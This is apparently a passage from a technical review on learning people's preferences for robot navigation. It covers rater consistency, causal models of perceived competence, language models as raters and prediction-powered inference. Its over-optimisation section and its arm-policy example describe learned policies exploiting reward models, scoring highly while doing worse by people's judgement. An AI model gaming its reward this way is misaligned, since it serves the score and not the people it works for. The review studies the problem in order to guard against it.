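| Misunderstanding | The same answer until somebody corrects it | Better information, a better view or a clearer question |

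If a rater picks their favourite path 81% of the time and answers the same question three times, the majority answer is their favourite with probability 0.81³ + 3 × 0.81² × 0.19, or about 0.91. With five answers, the probability is about 0.95. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and a rater who remembers their first answer may just repeat it. When raters share a taste, several people can be asked once each instead, which may partly explain why voting worked in the treasure maze.

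The same calculation shows why more answers can't correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the rater prefers a detour only because they wrongly believe the floor is slippery. Five answers will favour the detour with probability 0.95, so the extra answers strengthen the algorithm's wrong conclusion. Adding raters doesn't help if they all have the same false belief, for example because they all watched the same misleading video.

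When people disagree because their tastes differ, more data shows the disagreement more precisely but doesn't settle it. The robot would still have to identify the preferences of the person in front of it, and if it can't, somebody has to decide whose wishes it follows.

Repeating a question can reveal errors, but it can't distinguish taste from misunderstanding, because both produce consistent answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to correct any mistaken beliefs about the robot and ask again. If a resident has watched the robot brake reliably and still wants a metre and a half of space, the preference is probably a matter of taste. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the robot's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions. Any clips they see have to be typical of the robot, because a video of one good drive or one crash can also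 mislead people.

An algorithm could also try to infer people's beliefs and preferences together, and Shaheen and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this. But the same feedback often fits several explanations. For example, Elfie's detour fits both a rater who fears slipping and one who dislikes edges. A direct question about the risk of slipping, like the one in the trial, would help tell them apart.

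Some answers don't express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this about people who rate chatbots, citing decades of research in which people gave opinions they didn't really hold or formed a preference only when asked. Something similar may have happened in the blind-corner study by Shiba and colleagues. One participant realised only after seeing a diagram that the robot had stopped or slowed down, but had still filled in the questionnaire. Asking this person repeatedly can't reveal a favourite if they don't have one, which is another reason to let raters say that they can't decide.

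Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. In two sets of chatbot ratings, they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Purely random errors would have cancelled out in a large enough sample, so the inconsistent raters' answers were probably skewed in a particular direction. Harmfulness is a more abstract question than whether a robot came too close, so the problem may be milder for robot navigation.

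Consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. The same could happen with "smooth", which might describe the robot's movement or the person's own walk. Shiba and colleagues avoided relying on that one word by averaging answers to more specific questions, including whether the robot took people into account, whether it was unpredictable and whether it disturbed the participant. Their smoothness score may therefore measure something different from a direct rating of how smoothly a robot moved.

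## When a learned model can replace asking people

A model trained on people's ratings of a robot can replace further ratings only if four conditions hold. The model must be accurate about people and places outside its training data, and its accuracy should be judged against how much people agree with each other. The robot must keep behaving in ways that resemble what people have already rated. An average answer must be good enough, because the robot usually knows nothing about the person it meets. Finally, someone must be able to notice and undo the model's mistakes. Researchers have mostly tested accuracy, which is the easiest of these conditions to measure.

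### New people and new places

SEAN Together is a dataset of 2,964 ratings from 60 people who followed a robot through a simulated warehouse in virtual reality. The simulation paused at random moments, and the follower rated how competently the robot navigated and how clear its intentions were, each on a five-point scale. Each rating comes with a record of the previous eight seconds. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts these ratings from the robot's movement. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, including the neutral 3.

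In each round of their test, the model trains on 59 people's ratings and predicts the remaining person's, whereas *CHARM* splits its data at random. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted high ratings that were actually high) with recall (the share of actual high ratings that the model found). The random forest in the table is the best earlier model for these data.

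| | Causal model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, F1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Competence, share correct | 83.5% | 81.4% |
| Intention, F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Intention, share correct | 78.8% | 75.9% |

The published precision and recall imply that about 40% of the competence ratings were high, so always predicting "low" would be right about 60% of the time. For intention, it would be right about 52% of the time. The causal model does better than this, so it has some ability to predict strangers' ratings. Its scores may be slightly too high, because Diehl and colleagues used the same 60 people to choose how finely the model divides up movements.

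The test provides much less evidence about how well the model would work in new places, because all the ratings come from one task in one warehouse and the model leaves out walls and other pedestrians. Guiding someone through a warehouse is also a different task from meeting a resident in a corridor.

It is also hard to say how good 83.5% is, because only one person rated each moment, so we don't know how often people would agree. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025), a set of questions about navigation scenes, has answers from many people. On its measure of agreement with those answers, the average person scored 0.60, and always giving the most popular answer scored 0.74. A simple case shows why the second score is higher. If 70% of people like a certain way of passing and 30% don't, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always predicts "like" is right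 70% of the time. So a model can predict people better than they predict each other, but, like the formula for the wheelchair films, it can't be right more often than the share of people in the majority. The questions in *SocialNav-SUB* are about understanding a scene, so agreement about comfort might be lower.

### When the robot acts on the predictions

A model can predict ratings from things that don't cause them. In an example from Diehl and colleagues, competence ratings might be high when the follower is close to the robot, but moving the follower closer might not make the robot seem more competent. A model that relied on this distance would still pass a test on held-out ratings, but a robot that tried to maximise the model's score might crowd the person behind it.

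Diehl and colleagues tried to avoid this with a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. They drew the arrows themselves and learned the probabilities from the data. Four things affect perceived competence in their diagram: the robot's initial angle to the goal, the change in that angle, the robot's total turning, and the change in its distance to the goal. They drew the follower's movement as an effect of perceived competence, so the model's recommendations can't include moving the follower.

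When the model predicts a low rating, a search tries small changes to the robot's movement first, then larger ones. It stops at the first movement whose predicted probability of a high rating is above 0.9. In an online test, the researchers showed 80 people overhead videos of the original and generated movements. Each person saw both versions of ten scenes and rated how competent they thought the follower would find the robot.

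In scenes where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the generated movements raised the average from 1.96 to 3.59 on a scale of 1 to 5, closing a little over half of the gap to the maximum. That is a large improvement, though describing it as an 83% increase overstates it because the scale starts at 1. The same people rated both versions, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

But the original movements included a robot that stopped or turned away from its goal, while the new ones drove it straight towards the goal. A rule like "face the goal and drive" might have done as well, but the study didn't test one. The researchers also had to leave the follower's recorded movements unchanged, so in some videos the robot pulled away from a person who in reality might have hurried to keep up or stopped following. In one of the 20 scenes, the new path led towards a wall.

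The other half of the study used scenes where the follower had given a high rating but the model had wrongly predicted a low one. Viewers rated the robot's original movements in these scenes only 2.69 on average, which seems closer to the model's prediction than to the follower's own rating. The new movements raised the average to 3.42. If the robot's job is to satisfy its follower, changing its behaviour in these scenes might have been a mistake, even though viewers rated the new movements higher.

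Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, put a simplified version of the model on a real robot that drove around a lab and its corridors, without retraining it. They labelled 57 eight-second stretches of driving as competent or not, and compared their labels with the model's using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

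The kappa between the researchers' labels and the model's predictions was 0.88. If both called 70% of the stretches competent, chance agreement would be 0.58, and they would have agreed on about 54 of the 57. This agreement is high, but it is the best result from five possible cut-offs for the model's predictions, and kappa fell to 0.23 with the strictest one. The researchers also did the labelling themselves, and no pedestrian or user rated the robot.

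The model then took over the steering for a second at a time whenever it predicted low competence. The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance driven.

| | Straight | Corner | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time standing still, normal software | 1% | 47% | 12% |
| Time standing still, with the model | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Path efficiency, normal software | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
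| Path efficiency, with the model | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Predicted competence, normal software | 93% | 25% | 74% |
| Predicted competence, with the model | 81% | 65% | 88% |

The model helped at corners, where the normal software often stopped, and around obstacles. On straight runs it hindered the robot, and even its own prediction of competence fell. Predicted competence rose elsewhere, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the same model chose the movements and scored them. In some runs it steered the robot close to a wall or towards one. It had no information about walls, which mattered little when it only predicted ratings. Liang and colleagues suggest using it only where there is enough free space around the robot.

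### Over-optimisation

Training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Suppose people's liking for a robot that passes them at x metres is 4x − x², which peaks at 2 metres because a wider detour starts to look silly. Raters have judged passes at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and the reward model is the straight line that best fits their scores.

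| Passing distance | People's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (rated) | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 1 m (rated) | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 m (rated) | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 2 m | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.5 m | 1.75 | 7.83 |

The model's predictions are within 0.17 of people's ratings at the distances people rated. Training the robot on the model's score helps at first, as the robot moves from 1 metre away to 2. Beyond 2 metres, the score keeps rising but people like the robot less, and at 3.5 metres they like it no better than when it passed them at half a metre.

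Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model play the part of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed

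d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original ones. The passing example has the same form, with α = 4 and β = 1. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. Doing without a reward model doesn't remove it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline in methods that adjust a language model directly from comparisons.

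Both studies used stand-ins for people, and neither involved a robot, so they don't show how soon a navigation policy would start to get worse. But the cause applies to robot navigation too, because any policy in training produces behaviour that nobody has rated.

The search by Diehl and colleagues guards against this by considering only combinations of movements with more than five ratings, but it can still pick one that was rated highly by chance. The model has 4 × 4 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 possible combinations, with fewer than two ratings each on average. If a combination has six ratings and the table uses simple proportions, the probability exceeds 0.9 only if all six are high. A combination that people rate highly 70% of the time will get six high ratings out of six about 12% of the time, so a search through many such combinations will tend to stop at one whose estimated probability is too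 high.

Other safeguards are stopping training early, giving the learned reward a small weight alongside a hand-written one, and asking people about the new behaviour before training continues. Only asking people would reveal that 3.5 metres is too far.

### Average answers and hidden mistakes

Some decisions only require knowing what people prefer on average. The building's managers, choosing between two versions of the robot's software, need to know which one residents like better overall. The learned social navigation metric seemed better at predicting overall preferences like this than at predicting one person's score.

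An average is less useful to the robot in a particular encounter. The causal model's F1 score for competence had a standard deviation of 0.09 between people. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in six had a score below 0.69, and the robot can't identify those people beforehand.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on whether someone notices it and can undo it. When a network took over from the rater in *GUIDE*, a bad prediction could at worst spoil the training of a simulated treasure hunter, and the researchers could start again. If a delivery robot waits too long at every door, residents will complain and an engineer can change the setting. If it passes one resident uncomfortably close, that person may start using the other staircase without complaining. The robot then no longer records encounters with that person, and the remaining encounters look better. So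 managers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the model is right. Injuries can't be undone, which is a good reason to keep limits on speed and distance outside the learned model.

### Language and vision models as raters

Language models, and vision-language models that also take images, have learned how people behave from a lot of text and pictures. They might therefore be able to judge a robot's navigation without ratings from people in the building.

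*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) tests fairly directly whether a model can replace asking people. Experts drew three or four possible paths on photographs of places where a robot might drive, and 54 people chose the path they would take themselves while respecting social norms. A vision-language model answered the same question 12 times for each photograph. In most of the scenes, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths that people mainly chose. This is a low bar, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one two-thirds of the time if there are three paths and half the time if there are four. The photographs also can't show how fast anyone is moving, and how people would walk is only indirect evidence of how they want a robot to drive.

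In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a much stronger result for robot arms. Online workers made 8,749 comparisons between videos of six policies doing tasks in simulation, such as putting a carrot on a plate. A vision-language model scored the progress of each attempt from 0 to 100. The workers' comparisons and the model's scores ranked the six policies in the same order, which is very unlikely to happen by chance because there are 720 possible orders.

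But a ranking averages over many attempts, so the model can misjudge single ones without changing it. Jangir and colleagues describe a policy that got a high score by slowly lowering the arm onto the table, where the object happened to be in the way. A robot trained on those scores might learn to do the same every time. The simulator also gave the model the exact positions of the arm and the objects, which improved its agreement with people. A robot in a corridor doesn't have that information. Whether a robot passed someone politely also depends on that person, so a careful observer can't establish it the way they can establish progress on a task.

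In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used language models to supply the training labels. They had ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores stretches of robot behaviour. Each program compares two stretches, and a rule called Dempster–Shafer fusion combines the results. If one program gives the two stretches 60% and 40% of the points, the rule assigns a belief of 0.46 to the first being better, 0.30 to the second and 0.24 to "undecided". If a second program gives the same scores, the belief that the first is better rises to 0.59.

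That increase makes sense if the two programs make errors independently. Ten copies of one language model probably share many assumptions, so the rule may assign very high confidence to a shared mistake. Performance improved as the number of copies rose from one to three to ten, but hardly changed between ten and 20.

Robots trained on these labels did about as well as robots trained with scripted teachers on most of six simulated tasks, and better on two. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the labels with labels from a crowd of people. In a separate study, ten people had a robot arm bring a spoon to their mouths, and they preferred the version trained with *PrefCLM* to one with no personal adjustment. But the researchers had trained that version using the participants' own comments, collected before training and three more times during it. The study is better evidence that language models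 can turn people's comments into a reward than that they can work without those comments.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate people's requests into navigation settings. A vision-language model describes the room. One language model turns a request like "keep clear of me" into a written rule for that kind of room, and another turns the rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from people, distance from objects, and speed. A policy trained in advance for many different weights then drives the robot. Users can read and correct the rules, so a misunderstanding is easier to find and undo than in a neural network trained on ratings.

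On 27 scenes, the best language model's weights differed from the researchers' own by 0.10 on average, and the worst model's by 0.44. Twenty-four people gave the written rules more than 6 out of 7 for clarity, but they never saw a robot follow them. The researchers tested that separately, with five runs for each setting:

| | Distance from people | Speed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no request | 1.42 m | 0.24 m/s | 3.26 m |
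| Kitchen, "keep your distance" | 2.01 m | 0.09 m/s | 3.88 m |
| Kitchen, "take the short route" | 1.94 m | 0.09 m/s | 2.96 m |

The robot followed each request literally, but it also slowed down a lot. At these average speeds, the short route took about 33 seconds, compared with 14 when nobody had asked for anything. Someone who asks for a short route probably wants the robot to arrive sooner, so a correct translation of the request can still produce the wrong result.

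The system is also slow to react. Describing the scene took about 9.6 seconds and setting the weights another 3.3, long enough for a pedestrian at normal walking speed to cover about 17 metres. The low-level policy keeps avoiding collisions during this delay, but a person could come and go before the robot adjusts its behaviour. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the system may fail if a model's output includes a person who isn't there or omits one who is.

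Newer models outperform the ones in these experiments, so current error rates and delays should be lower. Better scene descriptions still wouldn't show what the residents of a particular building want. There is also little data for checking whether a model's ratings match people's. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, lists many simulators and datasets but few real-world benchmarks, and names one that uses human ratings.

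### Combining predictions with real answers

The managers don't have to choose between trusting a model and ignoring it. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few real ratings to correct a large number of predicted ones:

estimate = average prediction on the unrated clips + average of (human rating − prediction) on the rated clips

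Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and the model's average prediction for 1,000 unrated clips of a new driving style is 0.70. People rate another 100 clips, and their ratings average 0.08 lower than the model's predictions for those clips. Subtracting this overestimate from 0.70 gives a corrected estimate of 0.62 for the style's average rating.

The standard error shows how uncertain the estimate is:

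standard error = √(s²/N + g²/n)

The standard error of the estimated average rating is √(s²/N + g²/n), where N is the number of unrated clips, n is the number of rated ones, s is the standard deviation of the model's predictions, and g is the standard deviation of the gaps between people's ratings and those predictions. With N = 1,000, n = 100, s = 0.2 and g = 0.15, the standard error is about 0.016. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, averaging the 100 human ratings alone gives a standard error of 0.25/√100 = 0.025. To reach 0.016 without the model, the managers would need about 236 ratings, so the model cuts the number of ratings they need by more than half.

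A poor model makes things worse. With g = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.031, and the managers would have done better to ignore the model and average the 100 ratings. The break-even point is a gap deviation of about 0.24. How large the gaps are depends on how closely predictions and ratings correlate:

g² = 0.25² + 0.2² − 2 × (correlation) × 0.25 × 0.2

A gap deviation of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.80, which the learned social navigation metric reached with the ratings of people who watched videos. A gap deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. The managers can calculate the gap deviation, g, from the 100 rated clips to find out which case applies. A later version of the method multiplies the predictions by a weight that is smaller when the model is poor. With a correlation of 0.13, the best weight is about 0.14 and the standard error is just under 0.025,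 so the poor model does almost no harm.

The method works even if the robot's behaviour is new to the model, because the rated clips measure the model's error on that behaviour. It can therefore be used to check a robot after each software update. But the managers have to pick the rated clips at random from the same encounters as the unrated ones, and they can't use clips from the model's training data, because the model's errors would look too small. If the 100 ratings come from only five people, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because each person's ratings tend to be all high or all low.

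The result is still an average, so it can hide a minority who strongly dislike the robot. The managers could make a separate estimate for a group that concerns them, such as residents who use walking frames, but they would need enough real ratings from that group.

### Asking fewer questions

Researchers can also ask fewer questions if each answer tells them more. In the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues introduced, a rater may compare clips from two different rooms, so the choice may not reflect how the robot drove. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) avoids this by showing two complete paths through the same room, from the same start to the same goal, as Nayak and colleagues did.

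A trained policy normally takes the same path every time, so four policies were trained together with a penalty for choosing similar actions to each other. The penalty weakens as the robot gets closer to the goal, so that all four can still reach it. The four policies reached the goal in 91% of runs, compared with 94% for a single policy.

The researchers then trained a reward model on 15 or 60 comparisons and used it to adjust the robot. The table shows how close the robot came to the person on average, and how often it ran out of time.

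| | Closest distance | Out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comparisons | 1.2 m | 0% |
| Usual method, 15 comparisons | 2.5 m | 2.4% |
| *EnQuery*, 15 comparisons | 3.2 m | 6.8% |
| Usual method, 60 comparisons | 2.7 m | 9.6% |
| *EnQuery*, 60 comparisons | 2.1 m | 3.7% |

With 15 comparisons, the paired paths worked better than the usual method. From about 18 comparisons on, the usual method's reward model was more accurate. *EnQuery* kept less distance with 60 answers than with 15, which is odd, and de Heuvel and colleagues don't explain it.

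A program answered these questions in place of people. It always chose the path that kept farther from the person, so 3.2 metres counts as a success. Real residents might be confused by a robot that takes such a wide detour. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn a simple, consistent preference from well-chosen pairs. It doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with real raters, who are less consistent, though they should also find it easier to compare two paths through the same room.

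Asking people for their reasons can also get more from each answer. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had people compare videos of a simulated robot moving among three pedestrians and then explain their choice in a text box. GPT-4 identified the features each explanation mentioned. From "did not hit a human", for example, it extracted that the distance to people was high and that this was good. The system finds the part of the preferred clip where the distance was greatest and raises the reward for that part. A choice alone would have raised the reward for the whole clip, including anything irrelevant in it. Holk and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models picked up irrelevant features even after thousands of comparisons.

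Twenty people made 400 comparisons with a text box for explaining their choices, and another 20 made 400 without one. The robot trained with the explanations levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, and the other at about 0.6. Raters didn't judge the finished robots, so the result is better evidence of faster learning than of greater comfort. People with the text box gave a reason for about 61% of their choices. Writing takes time, so a fairer comparison would have given both groups the same amount of time instead of the same number of questions.

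The features GPT-4 identified matched a human reader's about 86% of the time. In 11.5% of cases, it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned. Holk and colleagues consider this more serious than missing a reason, because the robot can still learn from the ordinary comparison when a reason is missed, but it learns from a reason nobody gave when one is invented. Having raters tick reasons from a list, as Nayak and colleagues did for their off-road robot, avoids this error but limits them to reasons the designers thought of. *PREDILECT* has a similar limit, because GPT-4 could choose only from distance to the goal, distance to people and speed.

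Unrated recordings can also help, since they are much easier to collect than opinions. According to *STARS* (Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, 2026), studies with people produce small datasets with different robots, sensors and questions, and large models easily overfit to them. Tsoi and colleagues first train a network without ratings to compress and reconstruct how people and robots move relative to each other. A very simple model then learns from rated examples in this compressed form. This saved the most labels in recognising what pedestrians are doing. For predicting the ratings in SEAN Together, they describe the results only as highly competitive. Recordings of movement contain much more information about who gave way to whom than about whether people minded.
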